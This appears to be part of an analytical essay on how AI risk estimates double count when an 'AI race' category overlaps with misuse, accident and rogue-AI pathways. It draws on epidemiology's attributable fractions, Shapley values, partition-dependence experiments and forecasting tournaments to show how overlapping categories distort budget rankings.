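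All these calculations combine averages from different groups of experts, so the five probabilities in the table may not match any single expert's views. An expert who rated only competition did not have to check that the answer was consistent with anyone's view of weapons.

### The researchers' own warnings

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. They did not assess the joint probability, and they say the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Correlation would normally put the chance of at least one of the five below the 63% expected if the risks were independent.

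The survey paper also acknowledges that some risks overlap or interact but that its taxonomy "forced distinct labels". Its example is disinformation, which can damage trust in institutions. Another footnote says that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Neither passage discusses how raters should have treated competition.

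The study is less consistent about whether the categories are mutually exclusive. An appendix says that the taxonomy's creators intended them to be, and that the survey needed this because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. But the footnote on weapons says that the repository's creators assigned each risk to its most relevant category "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive".

The appendix's claim holds only for sorting descriptions of risks. The repository's creators could put each description in one category even if it suited several. The experts in the survey were estimating future events, and had no rule for assigning each catastrophe to only one of the 24 risks.

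### The experts' top three concerns

The experts also chose the risks that concerned them most. This time all 272 saw all 24 risks, and each could choose up to three. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

Competition tied for first on severity but is not among these five, so at most 21.6% of the experts chose it. For comparison, if the experts had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each one.

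The two rankings differ for other risks too. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have come to mind more easily, or that experts cared about things the severity scale misses. The raters also differed. The severity score for competition comes from people who claimed to know about competition, whereas three quarters of those who answered the question about concerns did not.

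The limit of three choices could also have affected competition in particular. In the severity ratings, an expert could give high scores to both the race and every catastrophe it might cause. An expert choosing three concerns had to decide whether to use one choice on the cause or all three on its effects. One expert, explaining their choices, described competition as "upstream" of many risks in five of the seven domains. Another expert with the same beliefs might have chosen weapons, misalignment and dangerous capabilities instead.

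The limit discourages people from naming the same catastrophe several times, but it does not produce a count by pathway. Policymakers also cannot tell from a risk's share of the choices whether the experts thought it likely, very harmful or neglected. One expert left out highly probable risks because governments and companies seemed likely to deal with them soon.

### What the figures offer a policymaker

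The survey gives policymakers reason to take competition seriously, since even the lower end of the confidence interval for the raters' estimated chance of catastrophe is 12%. But that interval mainly reflects how much the raters' answers varied, and does not correct for errors they share. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, that worried people may be more willing to join such a survey, and that people may be especially concerned about their own field.

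The scores give less guidance on how much to spend on easing the race instead of, say, protecting against bioweapons. If the competition score includes bioweapon attacks that racing made possible, the two programmes would partly prevent the same catastrophes. Charts on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* page rank the risks by severity and by concern, which makes them easy to compare despite this possible overlap.

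The 7% figure comes from a scenario in which governments and organisations act against AI risks in general, so the fall from 16.6% to 7% doesn't isolate the effect of less competition. If a law required safety tests before every release, companies might compete as hard as before, but fewer dangerous systems would reach the public, and an expert who counts by cause would lower the score for competition.

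This could be one reason why the score fell so much. Saeri and colleagues offer three other explanations for large falls: the experts may think a risk is easier to reduce, measures against it may already be under way, or a high starting figure may leave more room to fall. The last explanation cannot fully account for the fall in competition's score, which started lower than the score for weapons and cyberattacks but fell slightly further. Competition fell by about ten percentage points from 16.6%, and weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine from 21%. The comments give some support to the first explanation. One expert thought industry could make the race less intense, and proposed that developers form a jointly owned insurance company and police each other through it. That expert was less confident about competition between countries.

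The falls also cannot be added together. The four largest were about ten points each for dangerous capabilities and competition, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment. These add up to 37 points, but a measure that prevents one catastrophe may reduce all four figures, so the total could count the same catastrophe more than once.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that rivalry between companies or countries may be one reason the probabilities of some other risks remain above 10% despite mitigations. It concludes that safeguards on AI models may not be enough, and that some risks may require competition policy and international coordination. This argument treats competition as a cause of risk in other rows, so the 7% in its own row does not measure the problem that remains.

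Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A policymaker deciding whether to ease the race would also need separate estimates of the probability of a race-only catastrophe and of the risk attributable to racing. The survey's single score for competition does not provide these estimates.

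## How epidemiologists count causes that work together

Epidemiologists face the same overlap when several causes contribute to one death. Unlike the experts in the 2026 survey, they can start from observed death rates. A well-known example is lung cancer among men who worked with asbestos.

### Asbestos and smoking

Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) compared asbestos insulation workers with other men whose jobs exposed them to dust or fumes. Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, in *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers*, describe the group of 17,800 workers they followed from 1967 to 1976, of whom 2,271 died. A teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University, VCU's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, reprints the 1979 death rates, adjusted for age:

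| Worked with asbestos | Smoked | Lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years | Ratio to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11 | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | 58 | 5.2 |
| No | Yes | 123 | 10.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 602 | 53.2 |

Suppose the exposures cause all of these differences. If the men in the last row had never smoked, their rate would have been 58 instead of 602, so 90% of their deaths are attributable to smoking. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, their rate would have been 123, so 80% of their deaths are attributable to asbestos. Epidemiologists call these shares attributable fractions, and here they add up to 170%.

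Both fractions are correct. Removing both exposures would have prevented 591 of the 602 deaths, or 98%, and the sum is higher because most of the deaths needed both. Subtracting one rate from another separates the groups:

| What the death depended on | Deaths per 100,000 man-years |
|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11 |
| Asbestos only | 47 |
| Smoking only | 112 |
| Both together | 432 |
| **Total** | **602** |

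Smoking accounts for 112 + 432 = 544 deaths and asbestos for 47 + 432 = 479. Both totals include the same 432 deaths, just as two rows of the mixed table in the invented example included the rogue-AI catastrophes caused by racing. The formula for the share of a pathway that racing accounts for also works here. Smoking multiplies the asbestos workers' risk by 602/58, or 10.4, so smoking's share is (10.4 − 1)/10.4, or 90%.

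The rate of 58 is probably the least certain of the four, because it seems to be based on only 4 deaths. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review, puts the number of lung-cancer deaths in the 1979 study at 276. Muscat et al. (1995) list the study with a 4 in brackets after the 276, apparently the number of those who died who had never smoked. Even if the true rate were twice as high, removing smoking would prevent 81% of the deaths among men with both exposures, and the two fractions would add up to 160%.

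Other studies found a weaker combined effect. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pooled the results of 17 studies. In those that followed groups of people over time, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 2.7, smoking alone by 6.4, and the two together by 8.9. At those ratios, removing smoking would prevent 69% of the cases among people with both exposures, and removing asbestos would prevent 28%. These add up to 97%, but removing both would prevent only 89%, so a total below 100% can still count some cases twice.

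Researchers still disagree about how strongly the two exposures interact. In the 1979 figures, the ratio for both exposures together is close to the product of the separate ratios, 5.2 × 10.9, or about 57. The pooled studies did not support a multiplicative interaction, but *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* found results in men that were compatible with one. Both analyses found some interaction beyond addition, and any such interaction makes the fractions overlap.

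### Rothman's model of causes

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain such sums with a model in which a "sufficient cause" is a set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, but would not if any one of them were missing. Each condition in the set is a "component cause".

In their example, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and years later the person falls on an icy path with no handrail and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the missing handrail and the person's shoes may all belong to the set of causes. If any cause in the set had been absent, the fall would not have happened, so the fracture is fully attributable to each.

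A disease usually has several sufficient causes, each a set of components that together produce it, and removing one component prevents only the cases caused by sets that contain it. Some sets for lung cancer contain both smoking and asbestos, and others contain only one of them or neither. The sets also contain conditions that researchers may not have identified, such as inherited susceptibility, and many smokers never develop the disease because they lack some of these conditions.

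The leak in the 2023 overview of AI risks also fits this model. The race, the cut in security spending, the leak and the person with malicious intent are all component causes. If the catastrophe needed all four, it is 100% attributable to each, and the attributable fractions add up to 400%. Rothman and Greenland write that the sum over component causes "has no upper limit".

In the 1970s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that workplace exposures might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that too little was left for the workplace. Rothman and Greenland, who describe the dispute, call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that each case has only one cause. The 40% estimate may still have been wrong. But someone who argued that misuse and rogue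 AI explain most of the risk, leaving little for racing to cause, would make the same mistake as the critics.

In this model, the strength of a cause can also change while the way it works stays the same, because its effect depends on how common the causes it works with are. Smoking, for example, added 112 deaths per 100,000 man-years among men who had not worked with asbestos, and 544 among those who had. The multiplier for an AI race may likewise change with regulation.

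Either exposure alone might have been enough to kill some of the men. Removing only smoking or only asbestos would not have saved them, so neither attributable fraction includes their deaths. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe an analysis that sorts people into 16 response patterns. Two exposures have four possible combinations, and a person either falls ill or stays well under each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 patterns. We cannot tell from death rates how many people follow each pattern. The 432 is therefore the number of deaths that needed both exposures minus the number for which either would have been enough, assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone.

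### Keeping the total consistent

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a continuing debate among epidemiologists about whether the fractions from a single model may add up to more than 100%. Several methods keep the sum from exceeding that limit.

The simplest method is to report a joint attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if people removed several factors together. For smoking and asbestos, this fraction is 98%. It counts each case once, but it doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

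Sequential removal takes the factors away one at a time and credits each with the further fall in deaths. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* gives the rule:

PAF(j | S) = PAF(S and j) − PAF(S)

PAF stands for population attributable fraction, S for the factors already removed and j for the next one. For example, *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust accounts for the remaining 10.0%.

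The result depends on the order, sometimes heavily. To remove that dependence, the epidemiologists Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging over all possible orders, as *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* explains. The average is an application of the Shapley value, which game theorists developed to divide a group's gains among its members. Among men with both exposures in the 1979 study, it gives:

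| Order of removal | Credit to smoking | Credit to asbestos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 90.4% | 7.8% | 98.2% |
| Asbestos first | 18.6% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| Average | 54.5% | 43.7% | 98.2% |

The averages are about 55% of the preventable deaths for smoking and 45% for asbestos. An analyst can get the same answer by giving each exposure the deaths that depended on it alone plus half of the 432 that depended on both.

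The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of factors, from two orders for two factors to more than 3.6 million for ten. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* therefore recommends drawing at least 1,000 orders at random and averaging over them.

Removing smoking would prevent 90% of these deaths if the men still worked with asbestos, and 19% if the asbestos had already been removed. The 55% is the average of these two figures and describes neither situation, so it is not a forecast of what any health programme would achieve. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* uses Shapley values to compare obstacles in digital health, and presents these values as a way of allocating responsibility within a model, "not as a causal claim".

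Rothman and Greenland have a more basic objection to dividing causes. Some chickens develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds several breeds the same yellow corn would blame the genes, because only one breed turns yellow. If the farmer instead gave that one breed different feeds, the corn would seem to be the cause. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to assign each a share of the causation. The Shapley method splits the shared cases equally by convention, since nothing in the biology supports that split over another.

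### The Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) applies these ideas to the whole world. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (October 2025) reports results from its latest edition, which covers 2023. The researchers measure harm in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they spend in poor health, weighted by severity. The world lost about 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023.

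The GBD researchers report this total by disease and injury in one set of tables, and the part attributable to risk factors in another. (*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), a companion paper, covers deaths by cause.) Lung cancer is in the first set and smoking is in the second. The disease and injury categories do not overlap, so their figures add up to 2.80 billion. The 88 risk factors together account for 1.27 billion of the same DALYs. Adding the two totals would give 4.07 billion and count those 1.27 billion DALYs twice, the same kind of double counting as in the mixed table for AI.

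Risk factors also overlap with one another. The researchers divide them into three groups: behavioural (such as smoking), metabolic (such as high blood pressure), and environmental and occupational (such as air pollution). The groups account for 808, 507 and 445 million DALYs. These figures add up to 1.76 billion, which is 490 million more than the joint figure. A chart in the paper separates the overlaps:

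| Risk groups to which the loss is attributable | DALYs in 2023 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Behavioural only | 475 |
| Metabolic only | 221 |
| Environmental and occupational only | 165 |
| Behavioural and metabolic | 129 |
| Behavioural and environmental | 123 |
| Metabolic and environmental | 77 |
| All three | 81 |
| **Joint total** | **about 1,270** |

To calculate an attributable fraction, epidemiologists compare the present burden of a disease with the burden expected if exposure to the risk factor were at its safest possible level. That level is zero for smoking but above zero for some other factors, such as blood pressure, which people need to live. The safest level of competition over AI may also be above zero.

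Some factors act through others. A salty diet raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes heart disease, so the same case can be attributed to both salt and blood pressure. The researchers adjust for this with a table of 165 combinations in which one factor works at least partly through another. In an invented example, salt accounts for 20% of the cases of a disease and high blood pressure for 50%. Treating their effects as independent gives a joint fraction of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. But if salt does harm only by raising blood pressure, bringing everyone's blood pressure to the safest level would also prevent the cases due to salt, so the joint fraction is 50%.

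These adjustments depend on knowing how each factor works, and the researchers sometimes change their minds. They used to assume that lead caused ischaemic heart disease only by raising blood pressure. In the 2023 edition they estimate lead's effect on the disease directly.

### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI risks. An analyst can list AI catastrophes and their risk factors in separate tables, as some AI taxonomies already do, and report a joint figure for factors that overlap. If a race does harm by weakening security, the analyst can treat security as epidemiologists treat blood pressure and count that harm only once in the joint figure.

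The Shapley method also works. In the invented example with a total risk of 13%, making rogue AI impossible lowers the risk by six percentage points if it comes first and by three if racing has already stopped. Ending the race lowers it by seven points if it comes first and by four if rogue AI is already impossible. The averages are 4.5 points for rogue AI and 5.5 for racing, which add up to the ten points that doing both would remove.

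The risks from an AI race cannot be measured this way. Hammond and his colleagues could count the deaths in each of four groups of men. They could not observe how the smokers would have fared without cigarettes, so they compared them with men who had not smoked. There is no second world without an AI race to compare with this one, and no AI catastrophes have occurred from which to calculate a rate.

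Rothman and Greenland treat causal inference in epidemiology as measuring the size of an effect. The GBD researchers drew on more than 55,000 sources for people's exposure to risk factors and more than 3,800 for the size of the effects. An analyst of AI risk would have to estimate the equivalent of the four death rates by judgment, perhaps by asking an expert for the probability of catastrophe with both racing and weak security, with each alone, and with neither. The four answers would show how much overlap the expert assumes. But if the expert has misjudged how racing and weak security interact, the figures produced by averaging over the orders of removal will still contain that mistake, even though they add up correctly.

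## Experiments on how a longer list changes judgments

Every estimate of AI risk relies on judgment, and psychologists have found that people's judgments depend partly on the list they are shown. Adding the AI race to a list of risks could therefore change people's estimates and what they fund, even if nobody adds the estimates together.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but people usually judge the longer description more likely. It may remind them of possibilities they had forgotten, or draw their attention to ones they knew about.

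In one experiment, 120 Stanford students estimated the chance that someone who had recently died in the United States had died of a particular cause. Some judged natural causes as one category, while others judged its parts:

| Cause of death | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | 22% |
| Cancer | 18% |
| Any other natural cause | 33% |
| **Sum of the three** | **73%** |
| **Natural causes, judged as one category** | **58%** |

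The three parts make up the whole category, so the last two figures should be equal. The difference was larger for unnatural causes, where the parts added up to 53% but students who judged the category as a whole gave it 32%.

A longer list can make an estimate more or less accurate. More than 90% of American deaths at the time had natural causes, so the students' estimate of 73% with the longer list was closer to the truth than 58% without it. But fewer than 10% had unnatural causes, and the longer list made the students' estimate of that share less accurate.

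Tversky and Koehler found a smaller discrepancy when people estimated how often something happens in a population than when they estimated its probability in a single case. This is little help with AI catastrophes, because there is no population of cases to count.

### Doctors and longer lists

Experts show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half divided a total probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same with a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

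On the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but received 69% in total. Because the answers had to add up to 100%, the total for the other diagnoses fell by the same amount. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

The researchers then asked 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes:

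| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Sum** | **164%** |

Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the averages should have added up to 100%. They exceeded that by 64 points because different people each concentrated on one outcome and neglected the rest. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. The 2026 survey also asked about each AI risk separately, so its figures could be too high for the same reason, even if competition did not overlap with the other risks.

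The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half were asked for the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay and half for his chance of dying there. Their average answers were 78% and 21%. These add up to 99%, so the students had not simply exaggerated the chance of whichever outcome they were asked about.

A longer list can also change decisions. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. One version of the case mentioned sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and the other mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible. Although no one had added any probabilities, 20% of the students who read the short version thought a brain scan was advisable, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

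A funder who sees "AI race" on a list may react similarly and pay for work they would not otherwise have thought of, which could be an improvement. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break down broad categories and to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail.

### Probabilities that drift towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that when people must divide 100% among a list of events, their probabilities are biased towards an even division. The probability they give an event therefore depends partly on how many events are listed, an effect Fox and Clemen call "partition dependence". They suggest that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

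*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes the bias with a model that combines a person's underlying belief with an equal share for each event. A simple version is

judged share = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × s

where n is the number of entries, s is the share the person would give the event if the list had no influence, and w is the weight of the equal division.

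The earlier invented example had a 13% chance of an AI catastrophe, of which 1 point was race-only. If an analyst asks how such a catastrophe would come about, the race-only share is 1/13, or about 8%. Suppose that w is 0.3. With four entries, the result is:

| Entry | Share without the bias | Judged share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 31% | 29% |
| Accident | 15% | 18% |
| Rogue AI | 46% | 40% |
| Race-only | 8% | 13% |

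The judged shares still add up to 100%, so nobody has counted a catastrophe twice. But the smallest share has grown by more than half, while the two largest have shrunk. Splitting "race-only" into two equally likely entries, one for war and one for a gradual loss of control, would raise their combined share to 17%.

The bias may not lower the larger entries in every survey. In the 2026 survey, the experts divided their points among five levels of harm rather than among risks, so a bias towards even division would have pulled each risk's chance of catastrophe towards 20%.

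Wording alone can change which possibilities a question suggests. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked people about the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week. One wording drew attention to whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Another drew attention to which day would be the hottest, which suggests seven. People gave higher probabilities with the first wording.

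Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated that research with 603 Americans recruited online. They called the replication mostly successful, but they found weaker effects than the original had and concluded that the bias depends more on context than they had expected. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

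### Budgets that follow the groups

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found the same habit in six studies in which people divided money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over time or chose from a menu. People tended to spread their choices evenly, first across groups and then within them, so rearranging the groups changed their choices.

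Suppose a funder has a budget for misuse, accidents, rogue AI and the AI race, and splits it evenly because it lacks better information. If the four risks are listed separately, each receives 25%. If the same four risks are grouped, with the first three under "technical and security risks" and the race alone under "competition", an even split between the groups gives the race 50% and the others about 17% each.

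Real funders have more information than this, and they may use methods that do not start from an even split. The evidence from the original studies is also uneven. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of them with 607 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The effect sizes in the first two rows below are differences between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations:

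| Task | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Divide financial aid among students from different income brackets | 3.54 | 2.12 |
| Divide donations among charities | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| Choose wines from a grouped list | Found | Found |

Psychologists usually consider an effect of 0.8 large. In the replication, the effect on financial aid was still very large, but the effect on donations shrank by about two thirds. The original estimate for donations was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.12.

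The change in participants may explain part of the difference. The original financial-aid study asked students at Duke University about aid to Duke students. In PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed the replication plan, suggested that many people recruited online might never have heard of Duke, so the question would feel more hypothetical. He also thought the original statistical test was unsuitable for percentages and might explain the very large effect.

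Another weakness of the charity task is that some of the effect could reflect confusion about the instructions. People first divided 100% between two groups of charities, then divided a second 100% among the charities within one group. Cohen suspected that many would not understand the second 100% as a share of what they had already given to that group. A funder who works through a spreadsheet with a fixed total would be less likely to make this mistake.

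Experience may offer less protection than the original research suggested. Fox and colleagues found a weaker effect among people who knew more about wine, but Li found no sign that expertise made a difference. The original study measured expertise crudely, by how many bottles people had consumed, so it provides little evidence about people who have spent years studying AI risk.

One of the tasks has more clearly failed to replicate. In it, people choose sweets from several bowls, and the way the sweets are sorted into bowls is supposed to influence their choice. In three experiments with 300 participants, Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear evidence that it did. They do not dispute that partition dependence exists, only that this task reliably produces it. The financial-aid study is closer to a funder's decision than the sweets study is, but neither involved people who would have to answer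 for how money was spent.

### A tournament that asked for the total and the parts

If separate questions always inflated the estimates, forecasts of individual catastrophes should add up to more than a forecast of the total. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, allows a rough check. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, both from particular dangers and from all causes together. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

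| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Experts: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Sum of these three** | **6.9%** | **23%** | **0.46%** | **4.6%** |
| **All causes, asked directly** | **9%** | **20%** | **1%** | **6%** |

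Natural pandemics and other natural disasters would add about one point to each sum for catastrophe and almost nothing to the sums for extinction. With these included, only the experts' forecasts of catastrophe add up to more than the direct total. In the other three columns the direct total is higher, which is the opposite of what happened with causes of death and heart-attack patients.

The estimate of total extinction risk also covers dangers that had no question of their own. The superforecasters' median estimate was 1%, and the listed causes account for only about half of that. If the superforecasters had neglected unlisted dangers, the listed causes would account for much more of it.

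But the medians for each cause do not have to add up to the median total, even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people each expect a 9% risk from a different cause and none from the other two. The median for every cause is zero, while the median total is 9%. Another problem with the experts' figures is that specialists in each danger estimated that danger, while experts in all the fields estimated the total.

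The tournament also differed from the psychology experiments in ways that could reduce the bias. Participants saw all the questions, had months to discuss them and could revise their answers. A superforecaster who noticed that the parts added up to more than the total could correct the parts or the total. The physicians in Tel Aviv each saw only one question, so they could not make this kind of correction.

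A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), found something closer to the predicted pattern, with a more specific description again going with a higher estimate. The survey asked AI researchers how likely human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was. The median was 5% when the stated cause was future AI advances in general, and 10% when it was people's inability to control advanced AI systems, which is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Different researchers answered the two questions, so some of the difference could be chance.

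### Entries that overlap

Almost all of these experiments split a category into mutually exclusive parts. Participants in the first experiment didn't have to decide whether a death from cancer was also a death from a heart attack, and Redelmeier and colleagues told the doctors in their study that the patient had only one condition. An entry for the AI race, however, overlaps with the other entries on a list of risks.

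People can underestimate the likelihood of combined events as well as overestimate it. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which cannot be correct. The participants seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods. The errors did not come from reading "or" as "one but not both".

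If people average the entries in a list, adding an unlikely one would lower their estimate of the total risk. In the invented example, misuse, accident and rogue AI have probabilities of 4%, 2% and 6%, which average 4%. Adding a race-only entry of 1% lowers the average to 3.25%, although the true chance of a catastrophe rises from 12% to 13%. A race entry of 7%, counted by cause, would raise the average to 4.75%. Support theory would predict a higher estimate in both cases, so existing research does not settle whether a longer list raises or lowers the estimate.

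A direct test would assign people at random to different lists:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse, accident, rogue AI, other |
| 2 | The same, plus "war over AI" |
| 3 | The same as group 1, plus "AI race", with no further instructions |
| 4 | The same as group 3, but the race entry covers only catastrophes that fit none of the first three |

Participants in every group would estimate the probability of each entry and of any AI catastrophe, and would divide an imaginary budget among the same programmes. Half of each group would estimate the overall probability before seeing the list and half afterwards, to test whether seeing the list changes that estimate.

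Comparing groups 1 and 2 would measure the effect of adding an entry that need not overlap with the others. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show how much of the race figure comes from catastrophes that people also counted elsewhere. If the groups divided the budget differently, the list would have changed the funding decision without anyone explicitly adding the figures together.

No published experiment appears to have done this for AI risks. A feasible sample of about 340 people, with 85 in each group, would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Li found for donations. Detecting an effect half as large would require about four times as many people, which is more AI experts than most surveys can recruit.

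## How double counting changes the ranking of interventions

Funders and policymakers usually choose between programmes that reduce a risk slightly rather than remove it altogether. In the invented example from the first section, the chance of an AI catastrophe was 13%, and racing accounted for seven of those percentage points.

Suppose a funder must choose between two programmes that cost the same. Programme A cuts the effect of racing by 10%, perhaps by helping companies agree on common safety standards. This removes a tenth of the risk that racing adds to each pathway and a tenth of the risk of race-only catastrophes. Programme B funds technical research that cuts the probability of a rogue-AI catastrophe by 10%.

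| Pathway | Now | With A | With B | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4% | 3.8% | 4% | 3.8% |
| Accident | 2% | 1.9% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Rogue AI | 6% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 5.13% |
| Race-only | 1% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| **Total** | **13%** | **12.3%** | **12.4%** | **11.73%** |

A lowers the total by 0.7 points and B by 0.6, so A is the better choice, by a small margin.

### Errors in both directions

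An analyst who skips this calculation may estimate a programme's benefit as 10% of whichever row matches its name. In the pathway table, the race row is 1%, so A seems to remove only 0.1 points and drops to second place. This leaves out the 0.6 points that A removes from the other three rows.

In the opposite error, the analyst starts with 0.7 points, a tenth of the seven attributable to racing, then adds another 0.6 because A also makes misuse, accidents and rogue AI less likely. The total of 1.3 counts the 0.6 twice, because the 0.7 already included it.

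With equal costs, this second error leaves A in first place, where it belongs. It can still lead to a bad decision if A costs more. The last column below shows how expensive A could be, compared with B, before B looked like the better buy:

| How the analyst values the programmes | A | B | A looks better if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the total (correct) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 times as much as B |
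| 10% of a row, counted by pathway | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 times |
| 10% of a row, counted by cause | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 times |
| 10% of a row in the mixed table | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 times |
| Mixed table, plus A's effects on other rows | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.17 times |

If A cost one and a half times as much as B, the funder should choose B, but an analyst who credited A with 1.3 points would recommend A.

The table that counts by cause undervalues B, because its rogue-AI row includes only the 3% that would remain without racing, while B also prevents some of the catastrophes that racing causes. The mixed table values both programmes correctly because each of its rows is correct on its own. Its total is wrong because adding the rows counts some catastrophes twice.

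A funder who can afford both programmes should expect slightly less than the sum of their values. Together they lower the total by 1.27 points, not 1.3, because A has already prevented some of the rogue-AI catastrophes that B would have stopped. If A cuts the effect of racing by a fraction a, and B cuts rogue AI by a fraction b, the fall in percentage points is

7a + 6b − 3ab

The last term is negligible for small programmes, but if each programme achieved a 50% cut, the fall would be 5.75 points instead of 6.5. Adding up separate benefits can therefore noticeably overstate the total for ambitious plans, though the error is small for several small grants.

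### Budgets in proportion to risk

Some organisations set budgets by the size of each risk rather than by comparing programmes. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and then to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. They also cite the AI risk framework in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes that organisations have to triage because their resources are limited.

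If every catastrophe in the example is equally severe, dividing a budget in proportion gives these shares:

| Entry | Counted by pathway | Counted by cause | Mixed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 31% | 15% | 21% |
| Accident | 15% | 8% | 11% |
| Rogue AI | 46% | 23% | 32% |
| Race | 8% | 54% | 37% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

With the mixed table, rogue AI receives 32% of the money instead of the 46% it would receive with a table organized by pathway. The combined share of the three direct pathways falls from 92% to 63%. If the analyst also entered weak regulation as a cause responsible for seven points, the total would rise to 26 points and rogue AI's share would drop to 23%, without any new evidence about rogue AI.

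Correcting the double counting does not settle how to divide the budget. There is no double counting in either of the first two columns, but rogue AI's share is 46% in the first and 23% in the second. Dividing money in proportion to risk makes the result depend on how the analyst classifies the catastrophes, even when the total is right. It also ignores how much each kind of work would achieve.

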